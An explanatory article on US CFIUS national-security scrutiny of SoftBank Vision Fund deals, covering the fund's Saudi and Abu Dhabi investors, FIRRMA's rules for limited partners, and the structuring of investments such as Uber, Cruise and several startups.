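# CFIUS and US national-security scrutiny of SoftBank Vision Fund deals

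## The Vision Fund, its Gulf investors and the US review committee

SoftBank Group, the Japanese telecoms and investment company led by Masayoshi Son, launched the SoftBank Vision Fund in 2017. The fund raised about $98.6 billion, more than any private equity fund before it, and bought large stakes in technology companies, many of them American. Nearly half of the money came from Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF).

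The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of agencies, can review foreign purchases of American companies for national-security risks. According to Axios' *SoftBank's CFIUS workaround* (2018), the Vision Fund had always been subject to such reviews, and there was concern that scrutiny would increase if the Senate imposed sanctions on Saudi Arabia.

It is less clear what drew the committee's attention. It may have been the Gulf governments' money, SoftBank's own status as a foreign buyer of sensitive businesses, or SoftBank's ties to China. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Chairman Risks U.S. Security Shackles With T-Mobile* reported that in 2018 SoftBank was the largest shareholder in the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba and bought equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers that the US had branded security threats. CFIUS keeps its reviews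 confidential, so the evidence consists of company filings, a few official documents and what unnamed people told reporters.

### The fund and its investors

SoftBank announced the fund's first close, with just over $93 billion committed, on 20 May 2017. By December 2018 the total had reached $98.58 billion from 14 investors, according to securities filings compiled by CapEdge, a financial data site. PIF committed $45 billion, SoftBank $28 billion and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, $15 billion, according to The Economist's *Masayoshi Son prepares to unleash his second $100bn tech fund* (March 2019). Apple and the Japanese electronics maker Sharp put in $1 billion each. The chip designer Qualcomm and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn also joined at the first close. Later investors included Bahrain's sovereign wealth fund, the carmaker Daimler, Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison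 and three Japanese banks, for $7 billion in all, according to a Financial Times report cited in Caixin Global's *SoftBank’s Massive Vision Fund Plans for a Sequel* (2018).

Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi thus supplied $60 billion, about 61% of the fund and roughly 85% of the money from outside SoftBank. According to Axios' *The complicated future of SoftBank Vision Fund* (2019), each outside commitment combined a common interest, which earned a share of any profits, with a preferred interest, which paid 7% a year. The preferred part worked rather like a loan to the fund.

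The Gulf investors were limited partners, so they supplied money but did not manage the fund. The general partner, SVF GP (Jersey) Limited, and its main adviser, SB Investment Advisers (UK) Limited, managed it. SoftBank owned both companies outright, according to SoftBank Group's *SoftBank Vision Fund Announces First Major Close* (2017). The investment committee sat within the British adviser and in 2019 consisted of Son, the adviser's chief executive Rajeev Misra, and another SoftBank employee. On paper, then, the buyer was a Japanese-controlled vehicle whenever the fund bought into an American company.

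SoftBank's own board also included Yasir Al-Rumayyan, who ran PIF, and Yun Ma, better known as Jack Ma, who co-founded Alibaba. Son apologised for the two directors' absence from the company's annual meeting in June 2019, according to the transcript published by GuruFocus (2019).

### What the Gulf investors could do

The fund never published its partnership agreement, and accounts of the Gulf investors' rights differ slightly. The earliest, Axios' *SoftBank raises $93 billion for its massive tech fund*, dates from the day of the first close and relies on a single unnamed source for PIF's terms. According to that source, PIF could sit in on deal meetings but not vote, and could decline to take part in deals above a certain size. Negotiations over these and other terms had delayed the close by months.

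Two accounts from March 2019 suggest that the Gulf investors had stronger rights. The Economist reported that PIF could veto investments above $3 billion, and that people from PIF, Mubadala and other limited partners attended investment committee meetings as observers. That month, Son told CNBC that investments above $3 billion required the consent of both PIF and Mubadala, according to a short summary carried by Zawya (2019). Son's statement is better evidence than the anonymous account of 2017 because he spoke on the record and knew the contract, though the summary does not quote his words about consent.

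If PIF could only decline to contribute to a $4 billion investment in one company, SoftBank and the other investors could still go ahead by paying more themselves, whereas a requirement for PIF's consent would let it block the purchase. The 2017 account gives no threshold, so both versions may describe the same clause, or the terms may have changed in between. It is also unclear whether Mubadala had the right, since The Economist attributed the veto to PIF alone.

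In practice, PIF and Mubadala seem to have had real influence over large sums. Son reportedly planned to put another $16 billion into the office-rental company WeWork in late 2018. The Economist cites reports that PIF and Mubadala blocked the plan, and in January 2019 WeWork announced an investment of only $2 billion. Misra denied any conflict with PIF. Even if those reports are right, the influence they describe was over whether the fund spent its money. None of these accounts shows a Gulf investor helping to run an American company after the fund had invested in it, or establishes whether the observers saw technical information about the companies under discussion.

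SoftBank also often bought stakes with its own money and moved them into the fund later. It transferred 11 investments this way in the second half of 2018. Son did this partly because limited partners took time to provide their capital, and partly because some deals conflicted with PIF's existing holdings. The transfers needed the limited partners' consent. An American company could therefore sell shares to SoftBank and find months later that Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi had a financial interest in them.

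### How CFIUS worked before 2018

President Gerald Ford set up CFIUS by executive order in 1975. Its main legal power dates from 1988, when the Exon-Florio amendment authorised the president, acting through the committee, to review any merger, acquisition or takeover that could give a foreign person control of an American business. Congress wrote the committee's existing practice into law in 2007. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and the other members include the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, the US Trade Representative and the White House science office, according to a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2025). The director of national intelligence and the labor secretary take part without a vote.

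Until the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) of August 2018, the committee's power over company investments depended on control. The regulations define control broadly enough to include a minority stake that brings a significant ability to influence "important matters" at the company. A stake of 10% or less of the votes falls outside the committee's reach only if the investor holds it solely as a passive investment, with no intention of influencing management. Under the present rule, as Latham & Watkins describe it, access to nonpublic technical information or any governance right beyond voting one's shares also rules out passive status.

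For CFIUS, a foreign person includes any entity that a foreign company or government can control. SoftBank controlled the Vision Fund's general partner, so the fund would have counted as foreign even if every limited partner had been American, and CFIUS did not need the Gulf money to have jurisdiction. Under the control test, PIF itself would have been subject to review only if its rights gave it enough influence over the American company, and a veto over the fund's decision to buy does not clearly give it that influence.

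The Gulf money could still affect how risky a deal looked once CFIUS was reviewing it. The committee weighs the threat the buyer poses against the target's vulnerability. Latham & Watkins's list of relevant factors includes the investor's nationality, the extent of its ownership by foreign governments, and its close business relationships with third parties that pose a risk. All three explanations for the scrutiny of SoftBank fit on that list, so it is hard to tell from a review alone which of them mattered.

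Before FIRRMA, companies could choose whether to notify CFIUS of a deal. They had an incentive to do so, which remains today, because a cleared deal normally stays cleared, whereas the committee can open a review of an unnotified one at any time, even years after closing. The parties first submit a draft notice and revise it in response to comments. Once the committee accepts the formal notice, it begins an initial review, now limited to 45 days. If concerns remain, an investigation follows, usually limited to another 45 days. If the investigation does not settle them, the case can go to the president, who has 15 days to decide. FIRRMA revised the procedure, so these limits don't necessarily apply to the earlier SoftBank cases. Parties can also withdraw a notice and file it again, which restarts the time limits.

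Many difficult cases end in mitigation, in which the parties accept conditions in return for clearance. These might restrict the buyer's access to facilities or information, or its say in how the company operates. The president can also suspend or prohibit a deal, or order a buyer to sell what it has already bought. In March 2018 President Trump blocked Singapore-based Broadcom from buying Qualcomm, out of concern that the deal could indirectly give China an edge. Shawn Cooley, a lawyer who had worked on security reviews at the Department of Homeland Security, told Bloomberg afterwards that investors could no longer rely on being from an allied country. SoftBank, a Japanese company with large Chinese holdings, was an obvious example.

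### Sprint, Arm and Fortress

SoftBank had accepted CFIUS conditions before the Vision Fund existed. In 2013 it bought about 78% of Sprint, then the third-largest American mobile operator, for $21.6 billion. At the same time, Sprint was buying the rest of Clearwire, a wireless broadband company of which it already owned about half. The CFIUS conditions are unusually well documented because the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, which also had to approve the purchase, set them out in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order, Declaratory Ruling, and Order on Reconsideration* (2013).

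CFIUS required SoftBank and Sprint to sign a National Security Agreement with the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Justice. Sprint had to appoint an independent director, approved by those departments, to oversee compliance. The director had to be a US citizen living in the country, with security clearances and national-security experience. The departments gained the right to review and approve certain suppliers of network equipment and services, and a one-time right to make Sprint remove certain equipment from Clearwire's network by the end of 2016. The public terms did not name the manufacturer, but eWeek identified the equipment as Huawei's. Two years later, Sprint warned investors in its annual report, the *Q4 2014 Form 10K*, that the agreement limited its control over certain facilities, contracts, personnel and operations.

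Chinese equipment was the main security objection that outsiders raised with the FCC. The Communications Workers of America, a trade union, pointed to SoftBank's and Clearwire's dealings with Huawei and ZTE. SoftBank replied that its Japanese telecoms businesses kept Huawei equipment out of their core networks, and that only an affiliate used it, at the network's edge. The union had other reasons to object. *SoftBank/Sprint Deal Clears CFIUS Review*, by the trade journalist John Eggerton, notes that the union acknowledged restrictions might bring jobs to domestic manufacturers. But the deal's conditions also suggest that Chinese equipment was a concern. The government asked for power over suppliers and over equipment already in place, and the Justice Department told the FCC that it had looked at supply chain issues.

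Some of the agreement may also reflect what Washington would ask of any foreign owner of a national phone network. Germany's Deutsche Telekom also accepted security conditions when it bought T-Mobile. The Sprint case cannot show an effect of Gulf money, because SoftBank told the FCC that identified corporate holdings from the United Arab Emirates made up only 0.23% of its shares and those from Saudi Arabia 0.19%.

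SoftBank bought the British chip designer Arm in September 2016 for about $31 billion, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Acquisition of ARM by SoftBank*. CFIUS can review one foreign company's purchase of another if the target has American operations. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that the committee had cleared the Arm deal, and Bloomberg reported no conditions.

SoftBank then agreed to move 24.99% of Arm into the Vision Fund, which would count as about $8.2 billion of SoftBank's $28 billion commitment. It said certain investors had asked for this. Fortune's *Softbank Will Reportedly Put $8 Billion ARM Stake in Saudi Arabia Fund* (2017), a Reuters story based on Financial Times reporting, linked the decision to the fund's efforts to win Mubadala's backing. SoftBank Group's *SoftBank Vision Fund's First Major Closing* disclosed that the fund's documents made delivery of the shares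 conditional on a new CFIUS clearance. Until then, SoftBank would pledge the shares to the fund as security.

SoftBank was going to keep all of Arm's voting rights, and it stated that the limited partners would gain neither control nor any special commercial benefit. Arm's board and operations would stay the same. The main change was in who had a financial interest in a quarter of the company, yet the parties still thought they should go back to CFIUS. This is some evidence that SoftBank and its lawyers expected the fund's investors to matter to CFIUS, but it does not show that CFIUS had objected to the Gulf investors or would have.

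The last of these early cases was Fortress Investment Group, a New York asset manager that SoftBank itself, not the Vision Fund, bought for $3.3 billion in December 2017. When the deal closed, SoftBank Group (2017) said that it had all the necessary regulatory approvals and that Fortress would operate as an independent business under its existing leaders. The announcement did not mention CFIUS, but two people familiar with the review told Bloomberg that the committee had restricted SoftBank's control over Fortress as a condition of approval. The Real Deal (2023), a property news outlet, later described the condition as giving up day-to-day control, in an article about Mubadala's agreement to buy Fortress.

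Bloomberg's sources said the committee was concerned partly about the range of businesses that SoftBank and Fortress owned between them, more than about any particular asset. By then SoftBank's holdings included the Vision Fund's growing portfolio, so the Gulf-backed purchases may have added to this concern indirectly. But in Bloomberg's report, neither source named Saudi Arabia or Abu Dhabi as the reason for the restrictions.

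## The 2018 reform and its rule for limited partners

SoftBank took control of Sprint, Arm and Fortress, so CFIUS could review those purchases under the old control test. That test was harder to apply to the Vision Fund's deals. When SoftBank (2017) announced the fund's first close, the fund planned to buy minority as well as majority stakes, in fields that included artificial intelligence, robotics, communications infrastructure and computational biology. A minority stake might give the fund no control over a company. PIF and Mubadala were limited partners in the fund, so their interest in the company was only indirect.

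FIRRMA, which became law on 13 August 2018, dealt with both situations, though Congress was mainly worried about China. *US Finalizes CFIUS Reform* (2018), a memo by the law firm Skadden, describes growing concern among officials and lawmakers about investments that did not give the investor control. It cites as an example a January 2018 study by a Defense Department technology unit of the risks of Chinese venture investment in young American technology companies. Earlier drafts of the bill singled out "countries of special concern", including China and Russia, for stricter treatment. Congress dropped that provision and kept only a statement of concern and a requirement that CFIUS report on Chinese investment. As a result, the new powers applied to investors from almost everywhere, including Japan and the Gulf.

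### Stakes without control

FIRRMA made some non-controlling stakes reviewable, and the regulations call these covered investments. According to the rule's text in FindLaw's *Covered investment*, the target must be a TID US business, meaning one that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The foreign investor must also gain at least one of the following:

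- access to the company's material nonpublic technical information, meaning unpublished knowledge of the kind needed to design or make its critical technology
- a seat on the board, an observer's place there, or the right to nominate someone to the board
- involvement, other than by voting its shares, in substantive decisions about the company's critical technology, critical infrastructure or personal data.

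A covered investment has no minimum size. In an example from *Mandatory declarations* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a 4% stake is covered because the investor can send an observer to board meetings. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), which introduced the full rules, rejected requests to exempt small deals. It also explained that a right of access to technical information is enough to make an investment covered, whether or not the investor uses it.

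FIRRMA may have changed less for the Vision Fund than it seems. Skadden reported that CFIUS had generally treated a stake as controlling if it exceeded 9.9% or let the investor appoint even one director. The regulations are more lenient. In an example in eCFR's *Control*, an investor with 13% of a company and one of its seven board seats does not control it, provided its only other rights are standard minority protections. If Skadden's account is right, CFIUS could already review many of the fund's minority purchases before FIRRMA. The law would then have mattered mostly for small stakes and for making some filings compulsory.

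The reform took effect in stages. A pilot programme began on 10 November 2018 and applied the new power to companies working with critical technologies in specified industries. The full rules, which added infrastructure and personal data, came into force on 13 February 2020. The new power therefore did not cover a non-controlling stake that the Vision Fund bought in 2017.

The full rules exempt some investors from close allies, but only from review of non-controlling stakes. The Treasury initially chose Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. *CFIUS and the “America First” Investment Policy* (Heifetz and Grotto, 2025) also lists New Zealand and notes that investors rarely use the exemption because its criteria are so complex. Neither Japan nor any Gulf state is on the list, so the exemption would not have helped SoftBank or PIF.

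### The limited-partner test, applied to PIF

Investment funds often give their large limited partners a seat on an advisory board. Under section 800.307 of the rules (eCFR, *Specific clarification for investment funds*), such a seat does not make a foreign limited partner's indirect stake a covered investment if the arrangement meets six conditions. None of the six concerns state ownership, so a sovereign wealth fund can qualify.

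It is not publicly known whether PIF had an advisory-board seat, and its observers at investment committee meetings may not count as members. But the conditions still help show how the law would apply to PIF.

The general partner must manage the fund exclusively. The Vision Fund probably met this condition, because on paper SoftBank's Jersey company was the sole manager, with advice from another SoftBank subsidiary. If PIF's veto was strong enough, however, one could argue that the company's control was not exclusive.

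The general partner must also not be a foreign person, a requirement the Vision Fund clearly fails. Sidley's *Treasury Releases New CFIUS Regulations* (2020), another law firm's memo, explains that an entity organised abroad can count as American if its principal place of business is in the United States and no foreign person controls it. For a fund, that place is wherever the general partner, or someone acting for it, primarily directs the investments. Running the Vision Fund from California would not have been enough, because SoftBank would still have controlled the general partner.

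The fund fails the condition because it is not American-managed, so the failure affects its other foreign limited partners, such as Daimler and Foxconn, as much as Saudi Arabia's PIF. PIF could have met the condition by putting the same $45 billion into an American-managed fund.

Under two further conditions, neither the limited partner nor any advisory board or committee on which it sits may have the power to approve, reject or otherwise control the fund's investments, or the general partner's decisions about companies the fund has invested in. The limited partner also must not be able, acting alone, to dismiss the general partner, prevent its dismissal, select it or set its pay.

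The consent right over investments above $3 billion, which Son described in 2019, looks like a power to reject them. PIF would probably fail the condition on its own powers if it held the right itself, and if a committee of limited partners exercised the right, the problem would be the committee's power to reject investments. The weaker opt-out that Axios reported in 2017 fits the rule better.

Under the rule, CFIUS normally disregards waivers of conflicts of interest and of "allocation limitations", although it can count them in extraordinary circumstances. If the partnership agreement capped each investment at $3 billion and let PIF and Mubadala waive the cap, SoftBank's lawyers could have described the two investors' consent to a larger investment as a waiver of an allocation limitation. The limited partners' consent to transfers of SoftBank's own holdings into the fund fits the exception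 better, as a waiver of a conflict of interest, because SoftBank was on both sides of those sales.

A veto can also help give a limited partner control of the fund. The eCFR gives the example of a partnership in which two limited partners hold 49% each and the general partner holds 2%. If the general partner makes all the important decisions, it alone controls the fund. But if the limited partners can veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on company boards, each of them also controls the fund. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) contains the same example, so this risk predates FIRRMA. PIF reportedly had a veto, but no public account says that it chose the fund's representatives on company boards, so the Vision Fund matches only half of the example.

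Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Issues Proposed Regulations* (2019) warned that CFIUS treats a power to block important decisions as a power to make them. A limited partner that was otherwise passive might therefore control a fund if it had enough votes to prevent the general partner's removal for cause. PIF supplied about 64% of the money the Vision Fund raised from outside SoftBank. It is not publicly known whether outside investors could vote on removal in proportion to their commitments. If they could, PIF might well have had a blocking vote.

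The last two conditions concern the American company. The limited partner must not get material nonpublic technical information through its advisory role, and its investment must not bring any of the access or rights that define a covered investment. There is little evidence on whether PIF met these conditions. Observers in an investment committee might hear about a startup's finances and customers without learning how its technology works. The Treasury Department declined to set a general rule for what counts as technical information, saying it depends on the facts. The accounts of PIF's rights in the fund do not mention a seat on the board of any portfolio company.

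So PIF would have failed at least one condition and perhaps several. According to the Treasury Department, though, failing the test creates no presumption that an indirect stake is a covered investment. For its stake to be reviewable, PIF would still have needed access to technical information, board rights or a part in substantive decisions. The fund's own stake was reviewable because SoftBank was foreign.

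The pilot programme used a different test, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Treatment of certain investment fund investments* preserves as section 801.304. It required only that the foreign limited partner not be the general partner. PIF met that condition, and SoftBank's nationality did not matter. The Treasury changed the wording in the full rules to match the statute. Between November 2018 and February 2020, PIF's protection under the test therefore depended mainly on its vetoes and the information it received.

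In the pilot rule's examples, whether a limited partner came under review depended on its power over decisions. A limited partner that could approve the general partner's decisions about a company's critical technology came under review. A limited partner that could vote on the general partner's pay and its removal for cause did not come under review if it could not decide either matter alone.

### PIF's share of a typical purchase

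Suppose the Vision Fund paid $200 million for 20% of an American startup that designs a critical technology, and took a board seat. PIF had made 45.6% of the commitments to the fund, so its economic share of the startup would be 45.6% of 20%, or about 9.1%. Mubadala's would be about 3%.

These are shares of the capital, not of any profit, because the outside investors receive fixed 7% payments. Those payments had reached $1.6 billion by June 2019, according to Axios, and some of the money for them came from the same limited partners.

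PIF would have no vote in the startup, because the general partner would vote the fund's whole 20%. PIF also could not block the purchase, because the $200 million price is far below the $3 billion threshold. A 20% stake would cost more than $3 billion only if the startup were worth over $15 billion.

Under current rules, the board seat makes the fund's purchase a covered investment. PIF's 9.1% stake is not a covered investment on these facts, but it would become one if the startup gave PIF its unpublished designs. The eCFR gives a similar example, in which a fund is exempt from mandatory filing but a foreign limited partner receives a company's technical information. The limited partner's indirect investment then needs its own filing.

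### When a foreign government's share makes filing compulsory

FIRRMA requires the parties to notify CFIUS of some deals involving foreign governments. *Substantial interest* (eCFR, section 800.244) sets the thresholds: the foreign investor must acquire at least 25% of the votes in a TID US business, and the governments of a single foreign state must hold at least 49% of the investor.

For a fund that a general partner directs, only the government's interest in the general partner counts towards the 49% threshold. SoftBank owned all of the Vision Fund's general partner, so PIF's share for this purpose was zero, and would have been even if PIF had supplied 90% of the fund's money. PIF's and Mubadala's interests can't be combined to reach 49%, because the two belong to different states. The 20% purchase in the example also falls short of the 25% threshold.

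The Treasury's 2019 draft proposed a stricter test, which would also have counted a government that held 49% of the limited partners' votes. Paul, Weiss called this "puzzling" because the draft did not explain which votes counted. It is also unclear whether PIF would have met the test. If votes were proportional to commitments, PIF would have had about 64% excluding SoftBank's own $28 billion, but only 45.6% including it. The Treasury dropped this part from the final rule, explaining that the general partner is typically responsible for a fund's day-to-day decisions.

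Filing can also be compulsory when an American company makes critical technology that it would need a licence to export to the investor. Investment funds are exempt if their general partner is American-controlled or otherwise not a foreign person. The Vision Fund could not have used this exemption because SoftBank controls its general partner.

### Disclosing the limited partners

Even when a limited partner's own stake is not reviewable, CFIUS can ask about it while reviewing the fund's purchase. On 11 May 2023, the Treasury published guidance that CFIUS may request information on every foreign investor involved in a deal, directly or indirectly, including limited partners (quoted in full in Covington 2023). CFIUS may do so regardless of any agreement to keep an investor's identity confidential, and may also ask about investors' governance and other contractual rights.

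According to the law firm Covington, this reflected a change in practice. CFIUS had sometimes insisted on details of every limited partner, mostly in deals involving Chinese funds. But it had often accepted summary information from well-known fund managers in allied countries, or had not asked about investors with an indirect interest of less than 5% in the American company. Now it may ask for each limited partner's identity, contribution, location and links to foreign governments, along with any side letters, which are separate agreements between a fund and one investor. The parties have only three days to answer, or two if they used the shorter declaration form.

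PIF's identity was always public, and its 9.1% in the example exceeds the old 5% threshold, so the demand for documents matters more for a fund like SoftBank's. The partnership agreement and any side letter would show whether PIF had a veto or only a right to opt out, which cannot be determined from press reports.

### Money and influence

Skadden called the limited-partner rule "a major win for U.S. private equity managers". CFIUS had become much more aggressive in claiming jurisdiction over funds with American general partners and foreign limited partners. Skadden suggested that Congress may have decided such funds were a less risky way to bring in foreign money. The reasoning is that an investor can do little to harm national security, however much it contributes, if it can't choose the fund's investments, see companies' technology or help run the companies.

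A limited partner can have influence without a contractual right to it. A manager has good reason to listen to an investor that supplied nearly half of its fund, especially if the manager hopes to raise another. PIF's head, Al-Rumayyan, also sat on SoftBank's board, and none of the six conditions specifically covers such a seat. The Treasury recognized part of this problem when it refused to judge a fund's eligibility for the allied-investor exemption by its general partner alone, noting that limited partners "may have significant rights". Yet in the same document it decided to measure a government's interest in a fund by the general partner alone.

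The general definition of control is broader and includes informal arrangements between investors to act together, so CFIUS has some way to address influence that isn't written into a fund's agreement. The gap probably had little effect on whether CFIUS could act on the Vision Fund's deals, because SoftBank's ownership already made the fund foreign. It matters more for an American-managed fund with a large Saudi limited partner, where CFIUS may have no jurisdiction unless the limited partner's own rights provide it.

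## Uber, Cruise and the startups: deals of 2018 and 2019

SoftBank's ownership made the Vision Fund a foreign investor regardless of its other investors, so each American deal raised the question of what the fund could acquire before CFIUS approved it. At several companies, SoftBank invested first and delayed taking the votes or board seats that might need approval.

### Uber's empty board seats

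SoftBank completed its purchase of Uber shares in January 2018. It led a group of buyers that included the American investment firms TPG and Sequoia Capital and the Chinese internet company Tencent, according to Fortune (2017). The Los Angeles Times' *Uber completes sale of $9.3 billion in stock to SoftBank-led group* (2018) put the total at $9.3 billion. SoftBank itself paid about $7.7 billion, of which $6.6 billion went to existing shareholders at about $33 a share and a little over $1 billion went to Uber for new shares at nearly $49 each. By March 2019 SoftBank held 16.3% of Uber, more than any other shareholder.

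The deal gave SoftBank the right to two board seats. SoftBank planned to give them to Rajeev Misra, who ran the Vision Fund, and Marcelo Claure, then chief executive of Sprint, according to an unnamed person cited by Fortune (2018). Neither man joined the board. When Uber filed for its stock market listing in April 2019, it had 12 directors instead of the planned 17. Uber replaced its bylaws when it listed in May, and SoftBank's right to the seats lapsed.

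SoftBank needed CFIUS approval to fill the seats. Accounts conflict on whether CFIUS also reviewed the shares:

- In 2018, one unnamed person told Bloomberg that Uber was under review by CFIUS.
- In April 2019, a person familiar with the process told Bloomberg that SoftBank had begun the review process for the seats only in late 2018, and still had not formally filed.
- That same week Reuters interviewed Claure, by then SoftBank's chief operating officer. One version of the story, Saudi Gazette's *SoftBank picking its battles with US national security committee* (2019), reports that CFIUS had reviewed the investment, but that SoftBank had not initiated a formal review of the seats.
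- The version in Insurance Journal omits the claim that CFIUS had reviewed the investment. It reports only that SoftBank had completed the purchase but not the review it needed for the seats.

SoftBank's share-ownership filings are better evidence. According to SoftBank Vision Fund's *Uber Technologies, Inc — Director's Dealing 2019* (2019), the company holding the shares had given a third party a proxy over its votes above 9.9% of Uber's stock. The proxy would end automatically once CFIUS approved. The same wording appears in SoftBank Vision Fund's *Uber Technologies, Inc Director's Dealing 2021* (2021), which reports a sale of 38 million shares for about $2 billion. CFIUS had therefore not approved SoftBank's full voting stake when Uber listed, and probably still had not by January 2021, although the later filing may have repeated an out-of-date footnote.

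These filings best fit Bloomberg's 2019 account and the Insurance Journal version. They do not rule out a review, because CFIUS can examine a stake without approving it and can inquire about a deal that nobody has notified it of. But the filings are hard to reconcile with any suggestion that CFIUS had examined the whole stake and cleared it.

SoftBank owned 16.3% of Uber before the listing but kept only 9.9% of the votes, just within the 10% limit for passive stakes. This helps explain how it could complete the purchase without approval. SoftBank could not have claimed to be passive if it had taken the board seats.

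None of these accounts gives Gulf money as the reason SoftBank had no approval. Bloomberg reported that the fund's largest backers included Foxconn and investors associated with Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi, but did not report that CFIUS objected to them. Its source said the delay arose because SoftBank had first bought the Uber shares for itself, and moving them into the Vision Fund required approval from the fund's investors and took until late 2018. PIF and Mubadala may therefore have slowed the CFIUS filing only because SoftBank needed their consent.

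PIF also invested in Uber directly, buying $3.5 billion of shares in 2016. It held 5.3% of the company before the listing and had a letter agreement giving it certain information rights. Its head, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, sat on Uber's board while SoftBank's two seats were vacant. It is unclear whether CFIUS ever examined his seat, and PIF bought its shares before the committee's powers grew. Even so, having a Saudi official on the board makes it harder to argue that indirect Saudi money kept SoftBank's executives off it.

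The accounts do not attribute the delay at Uber to Chinese ties either, though there were several. Tencent took part in the purchase, and Cheng Wei, chief executive of the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi, was a non-voting member of Uber's board until August 2018.

### Splitting a purchase in two

At Uber, SoftBank used a proxy to hold shares without voting them. At smaller companies, the Vision Fund achieved much the same by buying two kinds of stock. Alfred Lee of The Information, a technology news site, described the method in autumn 2018, and Axios quoted his account and added to it. It worked as follows:

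1. The fund bought voting shares that gave it just under 10% of the votes.
2. In the same deal, it bought non-voting shares, which regulators tended not to examine closely.
3. CFIUS either reviewed and approved the deal or chose not to review it.
4. The fund could then convert some or all of its non-voting shares into voting shares.

Suppose the fund wanted 20% of a startup but less than 10% of the votes. It could buy 8.8% as voting shares and 11.2% as non-voting shares, which would give it 8.8 of every 88.8 votes, or 9.9%. Buying 9.9% as voting shares and 10.1% as non-voting would give it 9.9 of every 89.9 votes, or about 11%, because the non-voting shares reduce the total number of votes. Converting all the non-voting shares later would bring its votes up to 20%.

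Lee found this structure in the fund's deals with the data-management company Cohesity ($250 million), the car-sharing company Getaround ($300 million) and the camera maker Light ($121 million). Axios also found it in the deals with Automation Anywhere, a robotics software company ($300 million), and View, which makes smart windows ($1.1 billion). Together, the five deals were worth just over $2 billion.

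A later filing partly supports the report about Getaround. The company merged with a listed shell company in December 2022, and its existing stock, including some non-voting common stock, converted into voting shares of the new company. Two Vision Fund partnerships held 23.4% of the shares after the merger, according to SB Investment Advisers' *Schedule 13D* (2022). The filing does not identify who had owned the non-voting stock, and it does not mention CFIUS.

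The structure was designed for the control test, but even under that test, staying below 10% was not enough unless the fund was also passive. Axios wrote that conversion gave SoftBank "the control it really wanted in the first place". If CFIUS had agreed, it could have rejected any claim that the fund was passive and reviewed the first purchase.

FIRRMA made the 10% line less useful, because covered investments have no minimum size. Lee published his article shortly before the pilot programme began in November 2018. From then on, the fund could stay outside the new power at companies the programme covered only if it took none of the rights that define a covered investment until CFIUS cleared the deal. The split could still help with companies that weren't TID US businesses, because control was still the test for them.

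In May 2023, the Treasury published guidance that made it harder to buy in stages. It applies to deals that the parties must file with CFIUS at least 30 days before the "completion date". The Treasury now treats that date as the day the investor first receives any shares, even if its rights must wait for the committee's review. In the Treasury's example, a company buys 25% of another on 1 July but defers its right to control it. If filing is compulsory, the parties must file by 1 June.

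Covington argued that the new guidance contradicted the Treasury's 2020 explanation of the rules. Investors had understood that explanation to mean they could buy a passive stake immediately and file later, before they acquired control or board rights. The firm gives the example of a foreign investor that buys 4.9% of a company whose critical technology needs an export licence. The investor will buy another 4.9% and gain the right to appoint a director if the company meets certain targets and CFIUS approves. The company misses its targets, so the investor never gains that right. Under the new guidance, the parties apparently should still have filed before the first purchase, and risked a penalty of up to $250,000 or the value of the deal if they did not.

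Covington also found it unclear whether the guidance would apply if the parties agreed to the second purchase separately, two years after the first. The firm warned that the change would make it harder for startups to get money quickly.

If the Vision Fund made a split purchase today in a company whose technology required such a licence, it would probably have to file before paying anything, which would remove much of the benefit of splitting the deal. Where filing is voluntary, the fund could still pay first under the guidance. The Uber purchase resembled the Treasury's example, since SoftBank received the shares long before it could take up its board rights, but no filings were compulsory at the time.

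The reports on the five startups describe how SoftBank tried to avoid reviews, but not what CFIUS objected to. Neither Lee's description nor Axios' list of deals links the structure to a specific concern about Gulf or Chinese ties at any of the companies.

### The fear of Saudi sanctions

Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the kingdom's Istanbul consulate on 2 October 2018, just after Lee's article appeared. Axios later reported that Senate sanctions could bring the Vision Fund more CFIUS scrutiny. Of the reports on these deals, this one most directly presents Saudi money as a possible cause of trouble with the committee. However, Axios was making a prediction and did not attribute it to an official or anyone involved in a review.

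Axios did not know whether the murder had made it harder for the fund to do deals. SoftBank had negotiated most of the recently announced investments before it, and its deals took a long time to arrange, partly because Son usually wanted to meet the chief executive in person. Axios thought the number of deals announced in early 2019 might show whether the murder had had an effect.

The public record of the following months shows no clear effect on CFIUS reviews. Al-Rumayyan was still a director of Uber as it prepared for its May 2019 listing. In July, CFIUS approved the Vision Fund's investment in the self-driving car company Cruise, the fund's most sensitive known investment of the period. The people who described that review to reporters talked about China.

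### Cruise

GM (2018) announced on 31 May 2018 that the Vision Fund would invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary. The deal valued Cruise at $11.5 billion, and the full investment would buy 19.6% of it. Korosec (2018) reported in *SoftBank Will Invest $2.25 Billion in GM’s Self-Driving Car Unit Cruise* that SoftBank would pay $900 million at closing and the other $1.35 billion once the cars were ready for commercial use. The second payment also depended on regulatory approval.

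Under GM's *Purchase Agreement* (2018), SoftBank was to receive 900,000 preferred shares at $1,000 each for its first payment. At the deal's valuation, that payment would have bought roughly 8% or 9% of Cruise, so SoftBank again started below 10%. Investors often hold back money until a young company reaches a milestone, so this does not prove that SoftBank designed the payments with CFIUS in mind.

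The Vision Fund signed the purchase agreement but had transferred its rights to SB Investment Holdings (UK) Limited by the time the deal closed (GM Cruise Holdings, *Form of Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement*, 2018). That company was still the shareholder in October 2018, the date of the next agreement (GM Cruise Holdings, *Second Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement*, 2019). By March 2022, a Vision Fund partnership had replaced it (GM Cruise Holdings, *Eighth Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement*, 2022). The Gulf investors therefore may have had no financial interest in Cruise for at least the first few months. CFIUS could still have considered them if it expected SoftBank to move the stake into the fund, as SoftBank had done with its Uber shares.

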